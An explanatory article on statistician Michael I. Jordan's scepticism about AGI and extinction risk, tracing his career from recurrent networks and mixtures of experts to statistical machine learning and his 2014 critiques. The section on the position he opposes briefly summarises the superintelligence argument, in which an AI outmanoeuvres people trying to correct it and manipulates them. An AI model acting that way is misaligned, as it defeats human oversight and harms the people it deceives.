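# Michael I. Jordan's scepticism about AGI and extinction risk from AI

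## Who Michael I. Jordan is and what he disputes

Michael I. Jordan (born 1956) is an American computer scientist and statistician, and one of the best-known critics of the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon outgrow humanity and perhaps destroy it. He works on machine learning, in which computers fit models to data to make predictions or decisions. Today's AI systems are built with these methods, and Jordan regards them as important. His paper *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025) says that machine learning and constant data collection are affecting human life in an unprecedented way. But he disputes the usual account of where the technology is heading and what people should hope or fear from it.

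### Posts and reputation

Jordan came to machine learning from cognitive science, in which he earned his doctorate in 1985 at the University of California, San Diego. He studied there under David Rumelhart, a psychologist and neural-network pioneer. He taught brain and cognitive sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1988 to 1998, then spent the longest part of his career at the University of California, Berkeley, where he held a chair in both computer science and statistics. Spain's BBVA Foundation, which gave him a Frontiers of Knowledge award, credits him with ways of approximating calculations too large for any available computer, and with algorithms that spread one machine-learning program over hundreds or thousands of machines.

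He is now professor emeritus at Berkeley and works full-time in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for research in digital science. He was 70 when he spoke to Arthur Cerf for *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), an interview that the newspaper Libération ran on 4 October. At Inria he heads a new chair in "markets and learning", which reflects his current interest in combining machine learning with economics. Five French companies support the chair (Air Liquide, BNP Paribas Asset Management, EDF, Orange and SNCF), and the European Research Council has also funded his recent work. He also sits on the board of United Masters, a company that connects musicians with listeners and with brands that need music, and he advised on the design of its market.

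Jordan has emeritus status but still does technical work on the systems he criticises. ML Anthology's *Jordan, Michael I*, an index of machine-learning papers, lists 318 publications under his name, including three from a single leading conference in 2026. One of those three concerns test-time scaling, which means giving a model more computation when it answers. He belongs to the US National Academy of Sciences and is a foreign member of both the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to LSE's *A collectivist, economic perspective on AI* (2026), the announcement of a public lecture in London that October.

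In April 2016, Science reported that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had ranked Jordan as the most influential computer scientist. Profiles of him often attribute the ranking to Science itself. The institute used its academic search engine, Semantic Scholar, whose software measures the rate, context and newness of citations as well as their number. The reasoning was that a paper which inspired a later study has had more influence than one mentioned in the study's methods section. EdTech Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Spotlights Academia's Dominant Player* (2016) gives the figures behind his first place: 87,266 citations, an average of 9,420 a year over the previous three years, and 1,294 that the software classed as "highly influential". These figures are good evidence of how heavily other researchers had drawn on his methods by 2016, but they have little bearing on how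 well he forecasts.

Even so, Jordan does not consider himself an AI researcher, and the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026) introduces him with this point. He said something similar on 30 November 2026 in Thibault Schrepel's podcast episode *Michael I. Jordan on AI’s Knowledge Problem*, explaining that he had never set out to study "intelligence". His dispute with the field therefore begins with its vocabulary, some of which a newcomer needs to know to follow him.

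### The terms of the dispute

Suppose a bank wants to use machine learning to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. A programmer chooses a formula, or model, that turns facts about the applicant into a probability of repayment. The programmer leaves many of the numbers in the formula, called parameters, adjustable. The computer applies the model to thousands of past loans whose outcome the bank knows, measures how far off the predictions were, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. If the past loans resemble the new ones, the finished model will also predict fairly well for new applicants.

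Developers build a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by the same procedure on a vastly larger scale. The formula is a neural network, made of layers of simple units, that predicts what comes next in a passage of text. The correct next word is already in the text, so developers can train the network on very large amounts of it. They usually then train it further to follow instructions.

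Jordan says that LLMs belong wholly to the machine-learning tradition, and that only the massive quantities of human language used to train them were new. In his view, their output was fluent enough to seem like the work of a human-like entity, which brought the phrase "artificial intelligence" back into fashion. The phrase dates from the 1950s, but he holds that most of the important work in computer science over the following decades was in hardware, networks, search engines and eventually machine learning. He also argues that an LLM could just as well be compared to a culture as to a person, because anyone who uses one is dealing indirectly with the vast number of people whose writing went into it.

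Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, a French podcast episode from November 2026, also covers a related term, the singularity, in which progress runs out of control because AI systems design ever better AI systems. People apply these words very differently. According to the episode, Elon Musk wrote that month of having entered the singularity, while Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, maintained that true general intelligence was still out of reach.

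Jordan describes AGI as the goal of machines that would "surpass human cognitive abilities", and adds "whatever that might mean". Most people who use the term require only that machines match human abilities, so his definition is closer to superintelligence. He sees the succession of terms as a kind of inflation. "AI wasn't enough," he told Cerf, so people began to talk about AGI, and now about superintelligence.

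The last term is existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition is deliberately narrow, so a financial crash or a wave of unemployment that ruined millions of lives would not count if humanity could recover from it.

### The position he opposes

Jordan rejects the view that AI could surpass human intelligence and threaten human survival. The argument for it is roughly that thinking minds already exist in humans and nothing marks the human level as a ceiling, so machines may reach that level and pass it. They may do so soon, and the last stretch may go quickly once AI systems can take over the work of improving AI. Such a system would pursue whatever goals it had ended up with, and if those goals conflicted with human survival, it could outmanoeuvre the people trying to correct it. It might manipulate people or use their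 bodies as raw material. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in a 2014 book, and Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by a critic, breaks it down into its premises. By the autumn of 2026 the idea had spread well beyond philosophy. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) describes five scenarios for general French readers, including one in which an extremely powerful AI pursues its objectives without regard for human survival. Marichal (2026), in *Is Humanity an Engineering Problem?*, mentions a report in which two of the three so-called godfathers of AI, with 20 other researchers, expect an "intelligence explosion" from hundreds of AI agents working on a task without human direction.

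Some of the people who now warn of this danger are Jordan's former colleagues. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, co-wrote a 1991 paper with him about dividing a task among several small networks. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, was a postdoctoral researcher under him. The disagreement is partly between people who learned the same methods at about the same time.

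Jordan is just as impatient with the optimists. In the 2025 paper, he describes public discussion as asking people to choose between "hype or hysteria": either AI will solve humanity's most pressing problems and bring an age of plenty, or it will enslave or destroy the species. He also complained to Schrepel that the debate is split between those who want to build ever bigger models and those who expect the machines to kill everyone. According to the LSE announcement, he thinks both sides tend to picture AI as a single machine or agent and forget the network of people, institutions and markets in which it would have to operate.

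### Three separate claims

Jordan tends to make several objections at once. In one sentence of the 2025 paper, he complains that goals such as AGI are vague, that they carry a "whiff of Frankenstein", and that people promoting them neglect the social side of human intelligence. His writings and interviews contain three claims, one about capability, one about aims and one about danger. Any one of them could be true while the others are false, so the following sections treat them separately.

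Jordan's claim about capability is that machines do not think as people do. He made it in general terms in his 2018 essay on the AI revolution. In a passage of the 2019 version that Digital Scholarship reprints, he wrote that the field was very far from its goal of imitating human intelligence. More recently he has applied the claim to LLMs. They can seem to reason from evidence and weigh their own uncertainty, but Jordan calls this partly an illusion, because the models picked up the language of careful reasoning from the people who wrote their training text. He told Schrepel that LLMs have no error bars, meaning stated ranges of uncertainty around an estimate or prediction, and that they sound equally certain whatever a user tells them.

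This claim can be about process, meaning whether a machine reaches its answers the way a person would, or about performance, meaning whether its answers are as good. Jordan's remarks touch on both. A chess program that searches through millions of positions does not play the way a grandmaster does, but it still wins. The common definitions of AGI and superintelligence refer to performance, so a finding about process alone would not show that either is far off. Jordan also makes claims about performance, which later evidence can support or overturn. In 2025 he wrote that LLMs were "currently far from humans" in handling real-world uncertainty, and that they would remain untrustworthy for high-stakes decisions until their designers made uncertainty a central concern.

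The claim about aims is that copying people, which Jordan calls human-imitative AI, is the wrong goal for the field. He writes that "AI", as an aspiration, mainly calls up the 1950s project of building thinking machines that compete with humans, and that it leaves the effects on society as an afterthought. He would have engineers design whole systems in which many people and many machines interact, with social welfare part of the design from the start. This is a judgement about what is worth doing, so no test score could refute it by itself. It also doesn't depend on the capability claim. The 2025 paper allows that individual machines within such a system might be intelligent in the cognitive sense, and a person who expected AGI within five years could still agree with Jordan that it was a poor goal.

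Jordan holds that talk of extinction by superintelligent machines is science fiction and does harm. When Cerf suggested that he considered the very concept of superintelligence absurd, Jordan replied that it was "not absurd" but a science-fiction term. He doesn't object to people discussing it on the side, but he says it has become the dominant discourse, which he called "very, very harmful" for technological development, for young people and for the mindset of countries. Equitable Growth's *We call them “AI”, but that confuses and distracts us* opens with lines from his 2018 essay that express an early form of this worry, saying that the idea of a rival intelligence in silicon enthrals and frightens people and so distracts them.

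The two parts of this claim need different evidence. Whether advanced AI could cause extinction depends on the machines and the people who build and run them. The effects of talking about extinction depend on how students, companies and governments respond, so such talk could do harm even if the warning is correct.

The claim about danger does not follow from the claim about capability. Numerama's five scenarios include AI that makes biological weapons easier to create and AI that helps to set off a nuclear war, and neither requires a machine that thinks as people do or surpasses them in general. The reverse inference also fails, because machines might come to exceed people in every intellectual field and still remain under human control.

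## From Rumelhart's laboratory to statistical machine learning, 1980s to 2003

Jordan took his first degree in psychology at Louisiana State University in 1978 and a master's in mathematics, specialising in statistics, at Arizona State University in 1980, according to the career summary that accompanies his WLA Prize (2022). He told Alison Oliver in the interview *The rise of data science has forced us to consider our relationship* (2016) that Bertrand Russell's autobiography had set him on an intellectual career. This led him towards cognitive science, the study of how a mind can be a computation running on biological hardware.

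Over the next twenty years his subject gradually shifted from how people think and move to how a computer can draw sound conclusions from data. Much of the mathematics carried over from one stage to the next.

### The PDP group and backpropagation

Jordan worked among the PDP (parallel distributed processing) group at San Diego. The group modelled thinking with networks of simple units that all work at once, whereas many psychologists of the time described it as a series of rule-governed steps, like a computer program. The networks represent a word or an object as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and similar patterns tend to produce similar outputs. A network that has learned some examples can therefore usually handle new ones that resemble them, and it still works when there is a little noise. Rumelhart and James McClelland presented the approach in two volumes in 1986, and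 *Machine Learning in Psychometrics and Psychological Research* dates the rebirth of neural-network modelling to their publication.

The group's best-known method is backpropagation. Engineers had known since 1960 how to train a network with a single layer of adjustable connections, by comparing each output with the correct one and changing the connections in proportion to the difference. But a single layer can learn only simple relationships. Adding a "hidden" layer between input and output removes that limit but makes training harder, because nobody knows what the hidden units should output.

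Backpropagation solves this by calculating how much each connection contributed to the error at the output. Suppose an input of 0.5 reaches a hidden unit through a connection with an adjustable strength, or weight, and the hidden unit is connected to the output with a weight of 2. If the units respond linearly, raising the first weight by 0.1 raises the hidden unit's activity by 0.05 and the output by 0.1. If the output was too low, the first weight should therefore go up. The calculation multiplies the effects along the path (0.5 × 2), which is the chain rule of calculus. Backpropagation does this for every weight, starting with the output error and passing it back one layer at a time.

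### A network that produces sequences

Jordan's dissertation, *The Learning of Representations for Sequential Performance* (1985), dealt with producing many actions in the right order, as a person does when speaking, typing or playing the piano. Ordinary layered networks did not do this, because they turned one input into one output.

His main example was speech, which is harder than it looks because neighbouring sounds overlap. In the English word "freon", the soft palate can open for the *n* as early as the first vowel. In the French phrase *une sinistre structure*, speakers can begin to round their lips for a vowel six consonants before it. But they cannot also start the vowel's voicing early, because that would turn the *s* into a *z*.

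The design that Jordan (1986) described in *Attractor dynamics and parallelism in a connectionist sequential machine* became known as the Jordan network. It has two kinds of input. The plan units receive a fixed pattern that identifies the sequence, such as a particular word, and this pattern stays the same from start to finish. The state units hold a fading record of what the network has produced so far. After each action the network updates the record by a simple rule:

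new state = μ × old state + last output

The number μ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the influence of past outputs fades. Jordan fixed these feedback connections in advance, then used backpropagation to train the rest of the network to give the correct output for each combination of plan and state.

Suppose the plan stands for the tune *do, re, do, mi*. Each of the three notes has one output unit, μ is 0.5, and the state units start at zero. The first three steps go as follows, with the numbers in the order *do*, *re*, *mi*.

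| Step | State before the note | Note produced | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | *do* (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | *re* (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0.5, 1, 0) | *do* (1, 0, 0) | (1.25, 0.5, 0) |

The network has now played *do* twice, and a different note has to follow each time. If it kept only the last note, its state would be the same both times. With the fading record, the state is (1, 0, 0) after the first *do* and (1.25, 0.5, 0) after the second, so the network can learn to play *re* after the first and *mi* after the second. A different plan could produce a different tune from the same states.

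The overlap between speech sounds also follows from this design. States close together in time are similar, so an output that belongs to one moment tends to appear in neighbouring moments too. Jordan allowed this where it did no harm. During training he specified only the features that mattered at each step and left the others as "don't-care conditions", which generated no error. In his illustration, a network is trained only to make unit 1 fully active at step 1, unit 2 at step 2 and unit 3 at step 3. It will probably produce something like (1, 0.8, 0.6), (0.8, 1, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8, 1), with all three units active at every step. If a language does not allow some overlap, the trainer adds a constraint, for example that unit 2 must stay at zero during step 1. In simulations for a companion report, *Serial order*, the network mimicked measurements of overlapping speech sounds.

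The learned sequences were also stable. Jordan trained a network with two output units to trace a square and then started it from other points, inside and outside the square. Each time, the path moved back towards the square.

Jeffrey Elman later built a variant that feeds back the activity of the hidden units instead of the outputs, so it can carry forward information that has never appeared in an output. *Graded State Machines* treats his "context units" as comparable to Jordan's state units.

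Jordan was trying to explain how people speak, so he judged the network by how closely it resembled human data. His later objection to human-imitative AI is about what engineers should build, and does not apply to this kind of psychology. He told the neuroscientist Stephen Hanson in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) that he did not think the work worthless when he moved away from psychology and neuroscience.

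### Learning from the effects of actions

After his doctorate, Jordan spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Massachusetts before moving to MIT. In this period he worked on how people and machines learn to control movement. This is difficult because a learner usually sees the result of an action but not what the correct action would have been. Someone learning to throw can see that the ball landed a metre short, but not which muscle commands would have sent it the right distance. Backpropagation needs an error in the network's outputs, which here are the muscle commands.

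An obvious remedy is to try many commands, record the results, and train a network to find the command that produces a desired result. This can fail when several commands have the same result, because the network tends to average them. For example, an arm with two joints can reach a nearby point with the elbow bent to either side. The average of those two postures is a straight arm, which overshoots the point.

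Jordan and Rumelhart found a way round this, which they presented in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* (1991) and at greater length in a 1992 paper. They used two networks, a controller that issues commands and a forward model that learns to predict what each command will do. Every attempt, good or bad, supplies an example for the forward model, so it needs no teacher.

Once the forward model is accurate enough, it can translate an error in the result into an error in the command. Suppose again that the ball falls a metre short. The forward model estimates how the landing point depends on each part of the throw. For example, slightly more force might add ten centimetres, and a slightly later release might take off five. Passing the error backwards through the model therefore gives a correction of more force and an earlier release. Backpropagation then continues into the controller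 and adjusts its weights accordingly. Because the error comes from where the real ball landed, the corrections stop once the real throw is right, even if the model is imperfect.

Jordan and Jacobs applied the method to a harder case in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. The only feedback was a signal that the pole had fallen too far or the cart had run off the track, so their forward model learned to predict how soon failure would come, expressed as one divided by the number of steps remaining. If the model predicted at the next moment that failure was four steps away (1/4), its target for the present moment was five steps (1/5). The controller changed in whatever direction lowered this number, since zero would mean that the pole never fell.

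Eighteen of twenty runs ended with a controller that balanced the pole, and the other two got stuck. This was a good result because working settings were rare. Jordan and Jacobs searched a grid of 10,000 possible settings in the same region and found only 15 that worked.

Jordan helped to show, in small simulations, that a network can learn a model of how the world responds to its actions and use that model to act better. He therefore cannot base his later scepticism about thinking machines on the idea that networks only match patterns and never predict consequences. He would have to argue that such models are too limited in scope or too unreliable, and the pole-and-cart simulation provides no evidence on either point.

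### Mixtures of experts

A single network that has to do several different jobs has another weakness: changing its weights to improve one job often spoils another. One remedy is to divide the work among several small networks, called experts, and to add a gating network that determines how much each expert counts for a given input. The combined answer is a weighted sum:

output = g₁ × answer of expert 1 + g₂ × answer of expert 2 + …

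The gating weights g₁, g₂ and so on are positive, add up to one and change with the input. If two experts estimate a house's value at 200,000 and 300,000 dollars, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the system's estimate is 220,000 dollars.

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues identified a flaw in earlier systems of this kind, which trained the experts on the error of the combined answer. Suppose the correct answer is 10, two experts answer 8 and 12, and each has a weight of one half. The combined answer is 10, so neither expert is corrected, although both are wrong. Experts trained this way learn to cancel one another's mistakes, so the system uses many of them for every case.

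In the 1991 paper, Jacobs, Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton made the experts compete. They measured each expert's error separately and averaged the errors using the gating weights. In the example, each expert has a squared error of 4, so the average error is now 4 instead of zero. When an expert does better than the average on a case, training raises its weight for similar cases, and the experts gradually specialise. For their experiments, they used a refined version of this measure that treats the gating weights as probabilities, so that the expert that already fits a case best learns from it fastest.

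They tested the system on vowels spoken by 75 men, women and children. It had to identify which of four vowels a speaker had uttered from two acoustic measurements. Each expert could only separate classes with a straight line. A mixture of four experts needed an average of 1,124 passes through the training data, compared with 2,209 for an ordinary backpropagation network of similar size. Both classified 90% of the new speakers' vowels correctly. The mixture ended up using only two or three of its experts.

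Many of today's large language models contain layers of this general type, in which a gate sends each piece of text to a few of many experts. Jordan thus co-invented an idea used in these models, though he criticises the claims people make for them.

In his conversation with Schrepel, Jordan traced his view of how a group can outperform its members mainly to economics. The mixture of experts may have been an early source of his collectivist view of intelligence, since its limited members do together what none could do alone, but this link is only an inference, and his own recollection gives it little support. The 1991 experts also differ fundamentally from participants in a market, who have their own interests and may hide information, because one training procedure sets every weight in the system.

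### The same idea as a statistical model

*Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993), a memo whose journal version followed in 1994, kept the architecture but changed how it learned. Jordan and Jacobs arranged the experts in a tree, with a gate at every fork. More importantly, they described the whole system as a statistical model, a random process that might have produced the data. In this model, each answer comes from one expert, chosen at random with the probabilities that the gates assign for that input, and includes some random noise.

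This description made it possible to use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which statisticians had published in 1977 for problems that would be easy if some missing information were available. Here the missing information is which expert produced each data point. If it were known, standard methods could fit each expert separately to its own points. Since it is not, the algorithm alternates between estimating it and refitting the model.

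In the E step, the computer works out how likely each expert is to have produced each data point. Suppose the gate gives two experts weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for a certain input, and the true answer has a probability density of 0.1 under expert 1 and 0.4 under expert 2. Multiplying each weight by the matching density gives 0.06 and 0.16, so expert 1 gets 27% of the responsibility and expert 2 gets 73%, even though the gate gave expert 1 more weight.

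In the M step, the computer refits every expert to all the data, counting each point in proportion to that expert's responsibility for it. It also adjusts the gates so that their weights come closer to the responsibilities. Then it returns to the E step. No round can lower the likelihood, which is the probability (or density) that the model assigns to the observed answers. The process can still stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

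Jordan and Jacobs compared this with backpropagation on data from a simulated robot arm with four joints. Each system had to predict the joints' accelerations from their positions, their speeds and the forces on them. The two systems had about the same number of parameters and learned from 15,000 examples.

| Method | Error on new data (0 is perfect, 1 is no better than guessing the average) | Passes through the data |
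|---|---|---|
| Best straight-line fit | 0.31 | 1 |
| Backpropagation | 0.09 | 5,500 |
| Mixture of experts with EM | 0.10 | 35 |

The figures for backpropagation leave out the five of its ten runs that never reached a reasonable error, whereas all ten EM runs reached one. A pass of EM also involves more calculation than a pass of backpropagation, so the ratio of passes overstates how much faster EM is. Backpropagation runs stopped failing when Jordan and Jacobs updated the network after every example instead of after each full pass. Backpropagation also had the lowest error of any method they tried, though they advised caution about differences that small.

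The memo is good evidence for one of Jordan's lasting convictions, that machine learning owes much to earlier statistics. Its learning algorithm, the equations for its experts and gates, and two of the rival methods in its tests all came from the statistical literature. In the podcast episode *Michael I. Jordan*, he later described machine learning to Lex Fridman as an early form of engineering built on the statistical and computational ideas of previous generations. But the robot-arm result also shows why earlier statistics doesn't fully explain machine learning's progress. The neural-network method was slow and unreliable, but it was slightly more accurate, and developers later found ways to run it on an enormous scale.

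### Approximate inference and topic models

Statistical models with hidden quantities soon become too large for exact calculation. If a model contains 100 unknown yes-or-no facts, they can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, and an exact calculation may have to sum over every combination. Jordan became a leading developer of variational inference, which replaces that sum with a search for an approximation. The analyst picks a simpler family of probability distributions, for example one that treats the 100 facts as independent and so needs only 100 numbers. The computer then adjusts those numbers to bring the distribution as close as possible to the true one. Jordan published an introduction to these methods with Zoubin Ghahramani, Tommi Jaakkola and Lawrence Saul in 1999.

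These methods give only approximate answers, which usually look more certain than they should because a distribution that ignores the connections between unknowns tends to be too narrow. Anyone who works with them has to ask how far to trust a stated probability, and Jordan now asks the makers of language models a similar question.

His best-known application of variational inference is latent Dirichlet allocation, which he published in 2003 with David Blei and Andrew Ng. It finds the themes in a large collection of documents without anyone labelling them. The model treats a topic as a list of words with a probability for each, and a document as a blend of topics. To produce each word of a document, an imaginary author first draws a topic from the blend and then draws a word from that topic. ("Dirichlet" is the name of the probability distribution from which the blends come.)

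Suppose an article is 70% medicine and 30% law, and the word "court" has a probability of 0.001 under the medical topic and 0.03 under the legal one. The chance that a word in this article is "court" and came from the medical topic is 0.7 × 0.001, or 0.0007. For the legal topic it is 0.3 × 0.03, or 0.009. If "court" appears, the probability that it came from the legal topic is therefore 0.009 / 0.0097, or about 93%. In practice the computer starts with neither the topics nor the blends and has to estimate both from the words alone. It uses the same kind of inference as the E step, with a variational approximation because the exact calculation is too large.

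The result can look like understanding, since the program groups "court", "judge" and "appeal" without anyone telling it what law is. But it ignores word order, and a person still has to name the lists. Jordan therefore knew from his own work that statistics can recover meaningful structure from a large body of text without anything resembling a reader. That may have made him slower to see a mind in the fluency of LLMs, though this is a guess. The comparison is also a weak argument about LLMs themselves, because they can do far more with text than a topic model can.

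### His account of the move, and the dispute over backpropagation

Jordan told Oliver that he came to statistics through his work in cognitive science, which required two kinds of it. To model one person's thinking, he had to represent what that person already believed, so he used the Bayesian approach, which starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. To analyse his experiments and write software for many different data sets, he needed frequentist methods, which would be right in a known proportion of cases over the long run. He became curious about how the two approaches fitted together, and this eventually became his main interest. Berkeley recruited him in 1998 to connect its statisticians with its computer scientists.

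He also remembered Rumelhart as "a statistician at heart" who taught him to see cognition as statistical modelling. The historical review *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* independently supports this description, finding an early form of probabilistic inference in one of Rumelhart's models of perception. Jordan's later demand for error bars also clearly comes from this statistical view. In the same 2016 interview, he said that an artificially intelligent system has to make inferences and decisions in an uncertain world, "and so statistics is essential".

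Jordan gives psychology and brain science less credit for backpropagation. In his 2021 conversation with Hanson for AIhub, he recalled working next door to Rumelhart while Rumelhart was developing it. After studying control theory, Jordan realised that Rumelhart had reinvented the chain rule and the "co-state equations" of the 1960s. Engineers use these equations, for example, to calculate how a small change in a rocket's steering now would affect where it ends up. They work backwards in time from the end of the flight, much as backpropagation works backwards through the layers from the output. The engineers of the 1960s had no interest in the brain. Jordan said Rumelhart was somewhat embarrassed that his method sent signals backwards, which the brain does not do, but carried on because the method was so promising. Jordan concluded that it "had nothing to do with brain science".

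Hanson, who had also known Rumelhart well, objected that Rumelhart had not been thinking about control or optimisation when he arrived at backpropagation. Hanson said Rumelhart wanted to know how a system of many parallel units could pass information along and turn inputs into the right outputs, and happened to reach the same mathematics from "a totally different direction". Jordan agreed that Rumelhart's focus was psychology and the brain, and repeated only that backpropagation was Rumelhart's greatest achievement.

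The two men were largely answering different questions. Jordan's view of the procedure is well supported, since it is an application of calculus and would work equally well if brains did not exist. But his conclusion overstates the history, because the problem Rumelhart was trying to solve came from psychology. Jordan's own 1986 paper suggests mixed origins. In it, he presents backpropagation as a generalisation of the engineers' 1960 rule for single layers, and recommends such networks because they share the strengths of human performance.

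Neither version of the history is much evidence of how capable the resulting machines can become, and Jordan draws a more limited lesson from his. He told Fridman that science has "no clue how the brain does computation". He said he puts the point strongly because many young people hear "brain-inspired" and think a breakthrough is close. He had been attacking brain metaphors in public since at least October 2014, when Lee Gomes interviewed him for *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*.

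## 2014: objections to brain metaphors, big data and the singularity

Jordan's doubts first reached a wide audience in the autumn of 2014. In September he answered questions from users of the discussion site Reddit, and on 3 October he spoke to Gomes for IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. A reader copied some of the Reddit answers into *Michael Jordan 2014 Reddit* (velvel, 2014). In them Jordan listed many methods, from decision trees to the step-by-step error reduction that trains neural networks, and said the machine-learning community had discovered only later that they had a history in statistics. He also wanted machine-learning researchers to ally themselves with the people who build databases and computer systems "rather than focusing mostly on AI".

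The interview ran under a headline about "the Delusions of Big Data", and Jordan objected on his Berkeley laboratory's blog. He invited readers to guess the contents from the headline and first paragraph, then read the interview and compare. A contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, signing as Bob (2014), sided with Jordan. Gomes replied underneath that he had taped the conversation and that Jordan had approved the edited text with a few minor corrections. Jordan had not seen the headline, which an editor wrote, or the introduction, which Gomes wrote.

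The answers are therefore a reliable statement of Jordan's views, but the introduction is less reliable. According to the introduction, computer vision had got no further than physics had when Newton sat under his apple tree. Jordan had used the apple to say only that researchers had learned something important about vision but were far from understanding all of it.

### What deep learning had just achieved

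Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. Its great success by 2014 was in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program had five guesses for each photograph and scored an error if none was right. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the winner's error rate was 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton cut it to 16.4% with a deep network of 60 million parameters, while the runner-up's rate was 26.2%. Most entrants switched to such networks in 2013, and the best error rate fell to 11.7% that year and by almost half in 2014.

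Jordan thought deep learning's achievement was real but limited, and he found talk of a revolution "overwrought". He called deep learning "largely a rebranding" of the neural networks of the 1980s, and pointed out that the convolutional network, the type behind the recent success, dated from that period. It was good at naming the object in a picture, but he considered the machines of the day far from matching people's ability to take in a cluttered scene and work out what would happen if they sat on something or put one thing on top of another.

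Four months later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, against 5.1% for a trained person. The person's mistakes came mainly from failing to tell similar categories apart, such as the contest's 120 kinds of dog, and from not knowing that a category existed. The paper warned that this did not mean machines saw better than people in general, which was much the same point as Jordan's. But the error rate had fallen by four-fifths in under four years, and he gave too little weight to that pace. By 2017 it was 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers retired the classification contest.

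### The case against brain metaphors

Jordan's main complaint was that people took such results as a sign that engineers had learned how the brain works. He called this "patently false" and began with the artificial neuron itself. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a curve. A common choice is the logistic curve:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

If the inputs are 1 and 2 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.7, the weighted sum is 2 and the output is 0.88. A sum of 0 would give 0.5, and a sum of −2 would give 0.12. A bank could use the same formula to predict loan repayments. Statisticians call this logistic regression, and Jordan told Gomes that it dated from the 1950s and had nothing to do with neurons.

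In *Neural Networks*, Jordan and Bishop (1996) had shown why the logistic curve makes sense without reference to biology. If the measurements of two groups follow bell curves of the same shape and spread, the probability that a new case belongs to the first group is exactly a logistic function of a weighted sum. A single unit can only draw a straight boundary between groups, but a network that combines enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range. The comparison with logistic regression therefore makes the word "neuron" less impressive, but it gives little indication of what a large network can achieve.

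Real neurons are very different from artificial ones. Jordan noted that deep-learning systems have no spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send) and no dendrites (the branching fibres that receive signals). He said nobody knew whether a brain learns just by making small changes to the strength of its connections, as an artificial network does.

Later research supports his description of the artificial neuron as a "cartoon". *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews detailed models of human brain cells. In one, a dendrite responds to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single logistic unit cannot do this, because if each input raises its sum, both together raise it further. An artificial network needs several layers to imitate one such cell well.

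Jordan told Gomes that people should take inspiration wherever they find it, including from the brain. In the early 1980s, he said, the idea of the brain as highly parallel had helped computer scientists think beyond machines that do one thing at a time. But he objected to using the brain "to make claims about what we've achieved". He was harsher about chips built to resemble neural circuits, because their designers could not explain what the circuits were supposed to compute and relied on faith that this would become clear.

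Leading deep-learning researchers agreed with much of this. LeCun (2016), in *L'apprentissage Profond*, an inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, recalled Clément Ader, who copied the bat when building a flying machine in the 1890s. LeCun argued that the brain proves intelligent machines are possible, just as bats and birds proved that flight was, but that engineers should draw inspiration from the brain without copying it. He also told Gomes, in an interview excerpted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, that his least favourite description of deep learning was "It works just like the brain".

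Hinton disagreed more in his own Reddit session that November. According to KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014), he shared Jordan's feelings about hype but insisted that much of the motivation for deep networks came from looking at the brain. He also saw "a small chance" that the cortex really does use backpropagation, whereas Jordan thought it fairly clear that the brain does not. The 2014 ImageNet winner gives Hinton's first point some support, since its design drew partly on the Hebbian principle, the idea from neuroscience that connections strengthen between cells that are active together. This was the sort of loose inspiration Jordan accepted, but much more recent than his own example from the early 1980s.

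LeCun's aircraft, like the chess program that beats grandmasters, are a reminder that a machine can perform well without working as nature does.

### False findings in big data

"Big data" was the fashionable name for the enormous data sets that companies and scientists had begun to collect. More data usually protects against error on a single question, but a bigger database often has more columns (facts about each person) as well as more rows (people), and analysts can combine the columns. There are 1,023 ways to choose one or more columns from ten, and over a billion from thirty. Jordan told Gomes that among so many combinations, some will predict heart attacks perfectly by chance. *Frontiers in Massive Data Analysis* (2013), a National Research Council report by a committee that Jordan chaired, contains the same warning.

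Suppose analysts test one million hypotheses, of which 1,000 are true. With the customary 5% threshold, each false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing. The tests have 80% power, so each true hypothesis has an 80% chance of passing.

true findings = 1,000 × 0.80 = 800

false findings = 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

About 98% of the findings are false, although every test worked as intended. A stricter threshold removes false findings quickly, but with the same data it also removes true ones. The figures below assume standard two-sided tests and true effects of equal size.

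| Threshold | True findings | False findings | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 98% |
| 0.1% | about 310 | 999 | 76% |
| 0.001% | about 53 | 10 | 16% |
| 0.000005% | about 4 | 0.05 on average | about 1% |

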